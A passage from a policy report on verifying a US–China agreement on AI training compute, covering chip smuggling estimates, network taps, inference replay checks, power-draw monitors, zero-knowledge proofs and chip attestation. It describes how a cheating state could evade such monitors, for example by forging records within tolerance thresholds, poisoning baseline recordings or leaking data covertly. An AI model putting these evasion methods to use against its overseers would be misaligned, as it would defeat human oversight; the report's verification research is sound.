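The two results agree fairly well, though some of the same chips probably appear in both. The assumed detection rate affects the estimates most, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI chose a median of 25%, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.

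Counting smuggled chips changes the balance between the two countries. The figure of 1.12 million chips attributable to China appears to leave them out, since Epoch AI puts China's legal imports and domestic production at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's total by more than half, and the upper estimate would more than double it. The lower and upper estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 sites of the size that could complete the example run in 289 days.

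Smuggled chips aren't necessarily in secret data centres. Selling them is legal inside China, and most may be doing ordinary commercial work. Beijing could declare them if it joined an agreement, but American officials would have no sales records to check the declaration against.

Procurement records help show how the trade works. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about half a year, often as part of much larger contracts. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These cases are documented with names and dates, but they make up a very small part of Epoch AI's total.

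Estimates of smuggling can improve with time, because investigators who catch a regular smuggler often learn about earlier deliveries too. For this reason, Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illegal trades. Late discoveries are more useful for estimating the total smuggled than for a government that has to react before a training run ends. The largest case so far, in which prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in chips, became public long after officials had put a hold on the shipments.

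Export controls and chip accounting also conflict. A ban makes smuggling more profitable, and smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Legal sales leave a record but give the rival more computing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) discusses an American policy that researchers thought could let Chinese buyers get almost a million H200s, a more powerful successor to the H100. The chips would pass through an American laboratory on the way, but the institute writes that the United States would have little leverage to audit where they went once they were in China.

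### Chips made at home, rented or spread out

Nvidia's sales records don't cover chips that Huawei sells to Chinese customers. A foreign government could estimate Huawei's production from a factory's size and equipment, but it would need inspectors inside for a better estimate. Even production at Taiwan's TSMC, the most closely watched chip factory in the world, has escaped notice. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) from TSMC, and the US government found out only later.

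A secret project that uses weaker chips needs more of them. If Feith's comparison is right, a training run would take five to eight times as many of Huawei's best chips as of Nvidia's. More chips generally require a larger building and more people. So although China's domestic industry makes it less certain how many chips the country has, it may also make a large hidden site somewhat easier to see.

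Renting can hide who is using chips even when their location is known. Current American rules generally let a Chinese company rent chips in another country's data centre, with some restrictions on customers and uses. Epoch AI left such chips out of its smuggling estimate because they never entered China. Satellite images can show the building, and sales records may account for every chip, but neither reveals who is training what. The data centre's operator could report large customers, which would require the consent of the country where the chips are, but not the rival's. A treaty that counted computing by territory would miss this work unless third countries took part.

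Splitting a training run among many small sites is becoming easier. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, described work at Google DeepMind that made training across distant sites use network connections about 100 times more efficiently. He pointed out that much AI policy assumes powerful systems need large data centres.

More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If a verifier has only a 10% chance of finding any one site of 1,000 chips, and a run uses ten such sites, the verifier will find at least one about 65% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. But it also has to recognise what it has found, which is difficult because a single site looks like any other small data centre. The connection to the other nine may be visible only in network traffic or testimony.

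MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is optimistic that a country's own intelligence could find hidden computing under a treaty that has already gathered nearly all chips into monitored sites. A cheating government would then have few chips to scatter. If it used very small sites to stay under the treaty's limits, it would need tens of thousands of them, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI thinks no government could be sure that all the technicians would keep quiet.

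### Tips and short-notice inspections

Someone who works on a secret project can report things that satellites can't detect, including the project's purpose. Wasil and colleagues point to the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million. A foreign intelligence agency can offer money and a new home without the rival's consent, but it can't protect a source who is still in the rival's country. Inspectors would need the rival's agreement to meet staff regularly in person.

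The chance that someone reports a hidden project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 200 people and about 10% with 20. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes people decide independently, whereas fear or loyalty would affect everyone in the group at once. Still, it may help explain why the tens of thousands of sites MIRI describes would be so hard to keep secret, while a single site with 10,000 chips and a small staff might not be.

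A tip is rarely enough to accuse a government in public, but a challenge inspection can test it. One party names a place, and inspectors go there at short notice. The chemical weapons treaty allows these inspections, and Wasil and colleagues suggest them for data centres. In MIRI's proposal, the United States and China could each demand one on suspicion, and could also have sites inspected at random.

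Random inspections wouldn't achieve much without intelligence to narrow the search. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year. If 2,000 buildings in a country could plausibly hide 1,000 chips, 18 visits would cover less than 1% of them. If intelligence had narrowed the list to 50, including the right one, the chance of finding it would be 36%. Once inside, inspectors would easily recognise a large data centre from its racks and cooling equipment.

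The host agrees to challenge inspections when it signs the treaty, but it can still refuse when the inspectors arrive. It might refuse because it has something to hide, or because the building is a military headquarters with no AI chips in it. The other government would then have its original tip, the refusal, and perhaps some satellite pictures taken while the two sides argued.

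## Checking a declared data centre without exposing its secrets

At a declared data centre, the verifier knows where the chips are but still has to find out what they computed. The owner's records would show this, but they also contain the model's weights, its code and its customers' data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that Naci Cankaya wrote for MIRI in June 2026, proposes a way to check the records while revealing little more than a yes or no. Cankaya calls it a draft and published it to attract criticism. Some parts exist as prototypes, but nobody has built the whole system.

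Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government that works with all its companies to hide forbidden work, and the verifier is an equally capable government that wants to steal the prover's models. Neither trusts any chip it did not make itself. Confidential data may not leave the building, even in encrypted form, which is a strict version of the filterability Daley asks for. The equipment should take weeks or months to deploy and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

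### Following one request

Suppose country A runs a data centre, country B checks it, and someone sends a question to a chatbot there. A has grouped its chips into units of a few hundred, and the question reaches one of these units over a fibre-optic link. B has installed a network tap on that link. The tap copies the traffic, cuts it into pieces without interpreting it, and computes a hash of each piece. A hash is a short code that would change completely if anyone altered the data, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it.

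Only the hashes leave the building, and B stores them as a cryptographic commitment. A keeps the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which job. If A later substituted a more innocent-looking record, its hash would not match the one B holds.

A has to be sure that B's tap sends out only hashes. A splitter, which is little more than glass fibres fused together, gives A a copy of everything the tap sends. A computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that the two sets match. B could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light, so A's equipment converts the signal to electricity and sends it on as new light with slightly randomised timing. A second splitter lets B check that A has not changed the hashes.

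Later, B picks some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to an isolated room inside A's data centre. A must bring the matching data into the room. If the data are missing or produce the wrong hash, A fails the check.

The room contains at least three separate groups of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each group reruns the question through the declared model and compares the result with the recorded answer. This takes fast chips that B may not trust, so B's small trusted processor gives them the inputs but withholds the answer A claims to have got. A rigged chip then can't copy that answer and can only match it by doing the computation.

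Finally, the computers check that the job followed the agreed rules, for example that the model was on an approved list. A verdict leaves the room only if they all agree on it. If nothing is wrong, the verdict need contain only the hashes B asked about. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves and the two governments have to investigate.

Much of the technology for the taps is already on sale. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points to similar devices at the German stock exchange and writes that such taps can timestamp traffic at 800 gigabits a second or more. According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, in 2025 Ulyssean built a prototype tap for checking AI, and in 2026 the hardware engineering firm Amodo built one too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a version that needs no chip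 trusted by both sides, but that version is still a design with an estimated cost.

Taps are harder to use on training because the chips exchange huge updates. B would need to set up a perimeter around the whole cluster or tap a random selection of its internal links. Amodo is still testing whether simple splitters work on the fastest links.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits* favours slow connections between groups of chips, the less revealing method that Scher and Thiergart suggested. Its experiments suggest that such limits can separate training from inference. B would measure only the amount and rate of traffic, and those measurements would not show which model had answered a question.

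### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. AI chips perform a huge number of additions for every word they produce. The order of these additions depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling.

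These differences are tiny, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model, with its random choices switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs. *MarginGate* (2026) measured the effect of batch size (how many requests the chip processes together) alone. In two Llama models, changing the batch size altered 0.32% to 0.59% of tokens. At a rate of 0.48%, about 91% of 500-token answers would differ somewhere. If B treated every difference as cheating, it would accuse A over nearly every long answer.

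One solution is to measure how large the differences are. A model gives each possible next token a score, adds random noise and picks the highest total. If A records the seed of its random-number generator, B can add the same noise, and an honest answer should differ from B's only because of rounding. DiFR measures how far the total for A's token fell short of the total for the one B would have picked. Suppose B's totals are 12.31 for "large", 12.30 for "big" and 7.00 for "green". If A's record contains "big", the shortfall is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it contains "green", the shortfall is 5.31, and A probably ran something else.

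B can feed in the finished text and score every position in a single pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again one token at a time.

Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. They then made the provider depart from its declared settings, for example by compressing the model's weights from 16 bits each to 4, which saves computing. A state could declare the full model, run the compressed one and use the freed chips for something secret.

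| Departure from the declared settings | Tokens needed to detect it in two models of 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 100–500 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens | At most a few thousand |

With a larger model, Qwen3-30B, and honest providers running on two types of Nvidia chip, DiFR's standard score could not reliably detect when tokens were chosen slightly more randomly. It could when both sides used the same chips and software. An American verifier with Nvidia chips would probably find it even harder to check a Chinese data centre that uses Huawei chips.

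The results also allow a 1% false-alarm rate, which may suit a customer checking a supplier but would mean 10,000 false alarms a day in a treaty with a million daily checks. B could combine more tokens or set a stricter threshold, but the experiment was too small to show how well that would work at very low false-alarm rates. Its roughly one million tokens from each set-up make only about 3,300 separate batches of 300, too few to measure a rate of one in a million.

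TOPLOC, an earlier method, compares the model's internal state instead of its words. The provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer, and the verifier recomputes them. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold misses small changes such as compressed weights, though TOPLOC did detect 4-bit compression once they fitted a detector to each set-up. They also propose a more compact fingerprint that detects the same compression from two tokens. In their hardest test, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy TOPLOC reached with 32.

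Both fingerprints have the same gap. A provider could write text with a secret model, pass it through the declared one and record a valid fingerprint. The check would show that the declared model had processed the text, but not that the model had written it.

The other solution is to remove the rounding differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which Cankaya also worked on, finds that a verifier can reproduce an answer exactly if it knows the chip type, the precise weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and the size of each batch. Only the batch size changes during operation, and A can log it as a single number. The check becomes pass or fail, and A can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. So far Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay on a small model, with software that is not yet built for speed.

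A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact replay requires every piece of software in a data centre to behave predictably, and that any update could break the replay. Cankaya replied that the main programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions. That reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

If the two sides settle for a tolerance threshold instead, a cheat can forge records that fall within it. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested forged records of AI workflows, including some written to satisfy the threshold. As its title suggests, taking more samples does not make up for a badly chosen threshold.

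### Re-running a training run

A verifier can check training in a similar way. The prover saves the model's state at intervals and commits to each saved state and to the data used in between. The verifier picks an interval, repeats the training from the saved state and checks whether the result matches the next one. Researchers call this kind of record a proof of training.

Suppose the run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example is divided into 1,000 intervals. Repeating one takes about 2,900 chip-days on H100s. If ten of the intervals were false, 300 random checks would catch at least one about 97% of the time, but they would use 30% as much computing as the original run. An isolated room with 200 chips would need two weeks to repeat one interval.

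With a million intervals, 300 checks would take only about 900 chip-days in total. But A would have to store a million saved states. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 12 bytes each, that comes to 12 million terabytes.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a training run in which anyone can verify every operation on every piece of data. Its makers published the weights, data and method, and because ordinary computers can't repeat the whole run, they designed a system for many people to share the checking. This usefully demonstrates how to keep the records needed for such checks, but a state could not publish this much without exposing its secrets.

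Research on private models has mostly covered fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which takes much less computing. *ReplayAudit* (2026) repeats sampled intervals of fine-tuning on models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the auditor still receives the saved states and training data for those intervals. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) would keep the states and data inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor, and accept small numerical differences. Rival states would both have to trust the processor's maker.

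Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. These audits would not show how much computing went into a model.

### Finding undeclared work on declared chips

Even if every declared job is genuine, the same chips may also have run undeclared ones. A hidden training run needs data, and its owner will eventually want to take the trained model out. Cankaya's system therefore requires the recorded inputs and jobs to account for almost all the data that leaves a unit.

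Someone could still smuggle data out by radio, sound or the power cable. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. But the same leak could carry nearly two million words a day, which is enough for a secret model's answers.

B can also check that no secret model is stored in spare memory. It fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for the contents of random addresses and times the replies. To pass, the machine must overwrite whatever it held before. If A had kept some memory back, the machine would have to fetch the missing data from another machine, which takes one or two microseconds, compared with at most 0.2 for its own memory.

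Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole unit's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its disks several hours, and that the machines could do little else while this happened. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Amodo's experiments with memory wiping are at an early stage.

The electric current a GPU draws can also give clues about what it is running. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 hosted by Amodo and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier studies had used examples to teach software to recognise hidden AI training, but its detection rate fell as low as 43% for some disguises it had not seen. Kimpson instead trained the software only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar.

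The software flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training under each of five disguises. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

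The method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work, which has to come from A's chips. Kimpson showed that adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold was enough to hide one form of secret training completely. The monitor raised no alarm about the problem, and it passed a test with openly declared training, which it flagged more than 99% of the time. Kimpson used a very small model on a single chip and did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector.

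*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a power meter alone cannot rule out hidden work, because the cheat chooses how to do that work and therefore how much energy it uses. If B re-ran the declared work on its own machines, it could estimate how much energy A should have used, though differences in chips, firmware and cooling would leave some uncertainty.

### How many checks are enough?

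B can't re-run every job, so it checks a random sample. If 0.1% of jobs break the rules, each check has a 0.999 probability of missing a violation. The probability that 3,000 checks all miss is 0.999^3000, or about 0.05, so B has about a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. That chance is almost the same whether the data centre handles a million jobs or a trillion.

| Random checks | Chance of catching violations in 1% of jobs | Chance of catching violations in 0.1% of jobs |
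|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

These figures hold only if every check that lands on a violation detects it. Cankaya applies them to a site with 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. To complete the example training run there in a year, A would have to divert about 8,000 H100s, or 4% of the site's chips. If B sampled the chips' time evenly, 300 checks would almost certainly find some of the diverted time.

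Violations that need little computing are much harder to find. Suppose A answers 10,000 of the 17 billion requests with a secret model and records an approved one. With 3,000 checks a day, B would have a 0.2% chance of finding one on any given day. With a million checks a day, the chance would be about 44%, and over a month B would almost certainly find several.

With a million checks a day, B would get about one false alarm a day if one honest job in a million failed to match because of a faulty chip or a software error. A's secret model would add about 0.6 real alarms a day, so only 37% of alarms would come from cheating.

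B can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. The agreement will soon collapse if B treats every error as a violation, but if B gets used to dismissing errors, A can cheat and blame the equipment. The reader who questioned exact replay likewise pointed out that a cheat doesn't have to avoid the samples if the mismatches it causes stay within the usual number of false alarms.

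Running the check again would help if the fault was in the isolated room, because the second result should then match A's record. If a chip made a mistake during the original job, the error is in the record and will appear in every check, just as a false record would.

B could also look at the total number of errors. Over 30 days it would expect about 30 honest errors, and the secret model would raise the total to about 48. Such a jump would rarely happen by chance, so B would have good reason to suspect a violation, but it couldn't tell which 18 errors were violations. B would also need to know the honest error rate in advance, and A could inflate that rate by causing extra errors during the trial period, much as an operator could spoil Kimpson's recordings.

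Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system together, catalogue its typical errors and agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end with a finding of either malfunction or malice. The draft does not specify these steps. Each one would probably require A to reveal more, so B's false alarms would expose some of A's secrets even if A were honest.

### Proof without opening the records

A zero-knowledge proof could make the isolated room unnecessary. A would prove mathematically that a committed model produced a recorded answer, and B would check the proof without seeing the model or the question. B would still need the taps to link the proof to what the data centre had done.

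Such proofs work on real language models but take a lot of computing. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion. At that rate, if A had to prove each token separately, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. Cankaya gets a much lower figure, about 13 minutes on one chip, by proving a single pass over the finished answer.

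With random sampling, the amount of computation looks manageable. At the site with 200,000 chips, 100 of them could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, B could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya extrapolates from zkLLM's results that each proof would take about ten times as much computation, so the same assurance would require 1,000 chips. Looking for rarer violations in the larger model with a million proofs a day would occupy about 93,000 chips, nearly half the site.

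These proofs also work with whole numbers, so they do not exactly reproduce the rounding on real AI chips. Cankaya considers reproducing it exactly inside a proof an open problem. Standard systems hide the model's weights but reveal its architecture, including the number of layers, which a developer may also want to keep secret.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, identify a limit that faster computers would not remove. It applies to checks that depend on something outside the computation, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory experiment. In one of their examples, a company wants to prove to a buyer that its secret drug passes a test. To run the test, the buyer would need a sample, which would reveal the drug.

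Their proof uses a simplified version of this problem, in which the secret is the position of an all-zero row in a table of otherwise random zeros and ones. Anyone can look up single entries, but the table has far too many rows to search. A cheat picks an ordinary row and sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if that row were all zeros. The verifier can expose the lie only by looking at an entry in that row. A verifier that can catch such cheats must therefore also look in the correct row when the prover is honest, and so learns the secret.

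So no method can keep the secret in every check of this type, however long both sides compute. Some methods could still work in particular cases. The result doesn't affect claims that a computer can settle from the records alone, such as whether a declared run stayed below 10^26 operations. It matters more for claims that need human judgement, such as whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon.

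Chiesa and colleagues also offer a workaround. If the doctor or laboratory signs each answer, the prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed answers that support its claim. But the signer has to see the secret, and both sides have to trust the signer to sign only true answers. Two rival governments may find it hard to agree on a signer.

### What a yes or no gives away

In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor reads private files inside a secure enclave and may answer questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Even one-word answers reveal some information, so the design limits the auditor to about 80 bits a session. With four possible answers, each reveals at most two bits, so the limit is enough for 40 questions.

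Eighty bits are far too few to carry a model's weights, but two sessions could leak a 128-bit encryption key. A rival that chose its 40 questions well might also learn which training methods had worked. The limit restricts only the amount of information, and a few bits can be very valuable. Cankaya warns that even fewer than ten bits could do harm, because the isolated room holds weights and customer data.

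A verifier could also extract information by making its own equipment fail. In Cankaya's system, B's computers could deliberately disagree with the others, which would stop the verdict and send B one bit. Cankaya would limit such failures, but the limit can't be zero because equipment also fails by accident. If B learned which of a million daily checks had failed, its computers could in principle send about 20 bits by choosing which check to fail. At one failure a day, they could leak an encryption key in a week.

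Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. A device that examines a warhead must not reveal the warhead's design, so researchers put an information barrier between the measurement and the inspector. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a working system with about 500 simple electrical parts and no software or digital logic. It displays only a count on a row of lights, and both sides could inspect every part. An AI verifier can't make its whole system that simple, because re-running a language model needs chips with billions of parts. In Cankaya's design, only the splitters and one-way links are that simple.

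### The first pilots

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the project but gives no detection rates. Kimpson's experiment at Amodo tested the electric current of a single H200, not this combined system.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is setting up a test site with 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists three claims that the company will try to verify: where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded on them. The chips will keep doing ordinary work during the tests.

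The institute will run an independent red team of experts who try to defeat the system. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance, and both have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. Over 18 months, Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%, and to detect unauthorised movement of the chips and excessive network traffic. It also promises to fix every serious security flaw the team finds. Lucid has no results yet and says the design is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

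Lucid also summarises Amodo's review of the field, which found significant progress on the algorithms but much less on turning them into a working system. Security for the computers that re-run the work, secure installation of the taps and physical protection of the site were all behind schedule. Nobody had yet started adversarial testing of re-computation.

Sixteen chips are also far fewer than 200,000, and Lucid says scaling up is unsolved. Cankaya accepts that a state could practise attacks on a copy at home, but argues that an attack would have to get past every layer at once, every time. The published experiments have mostly tested one layer at a time, against disguises the researchers chose themselves.

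## Whether either side can trust the monitoring hardware

A monitoring device in a rival's data centre has to satisfy both governments. The verifier needs to know that the prover can't rig the device to send false reports. The prover needs to know that the device sends nothing beyond what the two sides agreed, and that nobody can use it to shut the data centre down. Nuclear warhead researchers call the verifier's confidence "authentication" and the prover's "certification".

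Ordinary AI chips don't give both sides reason to trust the monitoring. Suppose the United States relied on reports from Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre. China would wonder what an American company, subject to American law, had put into them. The United States would worry too, because Chinese engineers could open, probe or swap the chips. If the data centre used Huawei chips instead, China would feel safer, but the United States would have little reason to believe the reports. If China were verifying an American data centre that used Nvidia chips, it would depend entirely on its rival's hardware.

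### What a signed report proves

Manufacturers can build a chip that reports which software it has loaded, a process known as attestation. At the factory, the maker stores a secret key in the chip and certifies a matching public key. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of the software it has loaded. The verifier sends it a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the random number prevents an earlier reply from being reused.

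Attestation is most useful together with a secure enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes how an evaluator could use the two to test a developer's private model on private questions. Both parties first read the code that will run the test, and attestation shows them that the enclave is running exactly that code. Each then learns the final result and nothing else about the other's material.

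The newest AI chips can already do this, but the Board doubts they would withstand everything a state could try. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken commercial versions of these enclaves, and under a treaty the prover would have that access all year.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the right key produced it. The prover might have extracted the key from a real chip, or the manufacturer might have certified a key for a fake chip. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

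Inspecting the chip would not settle whether either side can trust it. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and a malicious change could involve very few of them. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Cankaya's stricter rule is that a government should never trust a processor it didn't make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it.

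Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop open, heavily scrutinised designs for the security parts of a chip, which the leading manufacturers could then adopt. Data centre owners have their own reason to want these features, because they make a model's weights harder to steal, and some versions are already common for that reason.

### What each kind of device can attest

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure device that would sit beside each AI chip, examine the data going in and out, and check the work against agreed rules. It is flexible because governments could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. Baker and colleagues treat it as a kind of network tap that both sides have vetted. Simpler versions could go onto existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chip.

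The Board describes a later generation of monitoring hardware, built into the paths that data and code take through the machine. This hardware could attest to any property of a computation, perhaps even if a state physically tampered with it.

Location reporting is much simpler. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres each way, so the chip can't be in mainland China. A slow answer is inconclusive, because ordinary network delays could explain it. A government enforcing an export ban mostly wants to know where the chips are. Verifying an agreement on training runs also requires knowing what the chips are doing, since a chip at its declared address could be doing undeclared work.

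Engineers could also attach power meters and bandwidth monitors to chips already in use. These devices would sign their readings and show whether anyone had tampered with them.

| Device | What its reports can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the AI chip | Which software ran, and a log of the work | Whether someone else has the key |
| FlexHEG | In principle, any agreed property of the computation | Whether anyone can build it securely enough |
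| Location reporting | That the chip is within a certain distance of a server | What the chip is computing |
| Power meter | How much energy the chip used, and when | What work used the energy |
| Bandwidth monitor | How much data the chips exchanged, and when | What the data meant |

Simple monitoring devices have access to less information, so they can leak less. A power meter that sent every reading to a rival would reveal when the data centre was busy, whereas a compromised FlexHEG could reveal the model itself.

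Monitoring hardware that can block a forbidden training run can probably block a permitted one too. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A government that doubted this safeguard would fear that its rival might use the hardware to block permitted runs in a crisis.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China raised this fear publicly on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. According to Caixin Global's *Nvidia summoned by Beijing over security risks* (2025), the regulator asserted that the H20 had a backdoor, or hidden means of access, because it contained tracking and remote shutdown technology.

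The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature, but it did not describe a specific flaw. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took the remark about lawmakers as a reference to the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced that May.

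Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*, Associated Press). The company then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that chips should not have kill switches, and criticised proposals to require them.

The regulator had also told Nvidia to submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). That was difficult because demonstrating what a chip does doesn't prove that it has no hidden functions, which is another case of the completeness problem. Beijing may also have had commercial reasons to make buyers nervous about American chips, so the episode doesn't show how seriously its engineers took the risk.

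### American plans to track chips

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad within a year of the act becoming law. One mechanism would be enough, such as a location signal or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that a smuggler could move the chips before a scheduled audit.

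The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" that same month. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about the conversation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review.

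Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tool. At the time, it covered more than 100,000 chips, or about one for every 200 frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia had earlier opposed tighter controls.

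Congress was also close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The bill would require businesses to track their chips and would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had not yet voted on it.

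### How export enforcement affects trust

A treaty could use much the same technology as Fleet Intelligence, but for a different purpose. The American government uses location records to help keep restricted chips out of China. Under a treaty, each government would receive reports about the other's chips, and both would have agreed on what the reports contained. Chinese officials who first see the technology used to enforce export controls may doubt that the treaty version is any different.

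Nvidia is also talking to two governments that want opposite assurances. Congress wants to hear that the company can track its chips. The more convincingly Nvidia says so, the more it supports the Chinese regulator's claim that tracking technology is ready, and China then has only Nvidia's word that the H20 doesn't contain it.

Export enforcement could also reduce the number of chips a treaty can monitor. If China can't buy American chips, its companies will use more of Huawei's, and an American tracking tool won't cover those. People who run smuggled chips have a strong reason to disable tracking software, so the chips that are hardest to count would also be the least likely to report their location.

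Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how a foreign customer used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to the whole country. Chinese buyers could then accept monitoring in exchange for better chips. This would work only if the monitoring revealed little beyond the agreed use and the United States kept selling.

There is still little evidence on Chinese attitudes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy condemned the Chip Security Act and two other export bills in July 2026, accusing the United States of "weaponising" trade and technology and of damaging supply chains. The embassy was objecting to the restrictions themselves. Neither its statement nor the H20 dispute shows how China would treat a device that its own engineers had helped design.

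### Methods from warhead inspections

Nuclear researchers developed several methods, including designing a device together. In 2007, Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began a joint project on how inspectors from a country like Norway could check a warhead without learning how to make one. They built an information barrier that takes in a detailed radiation reading and shows only a green or red light.

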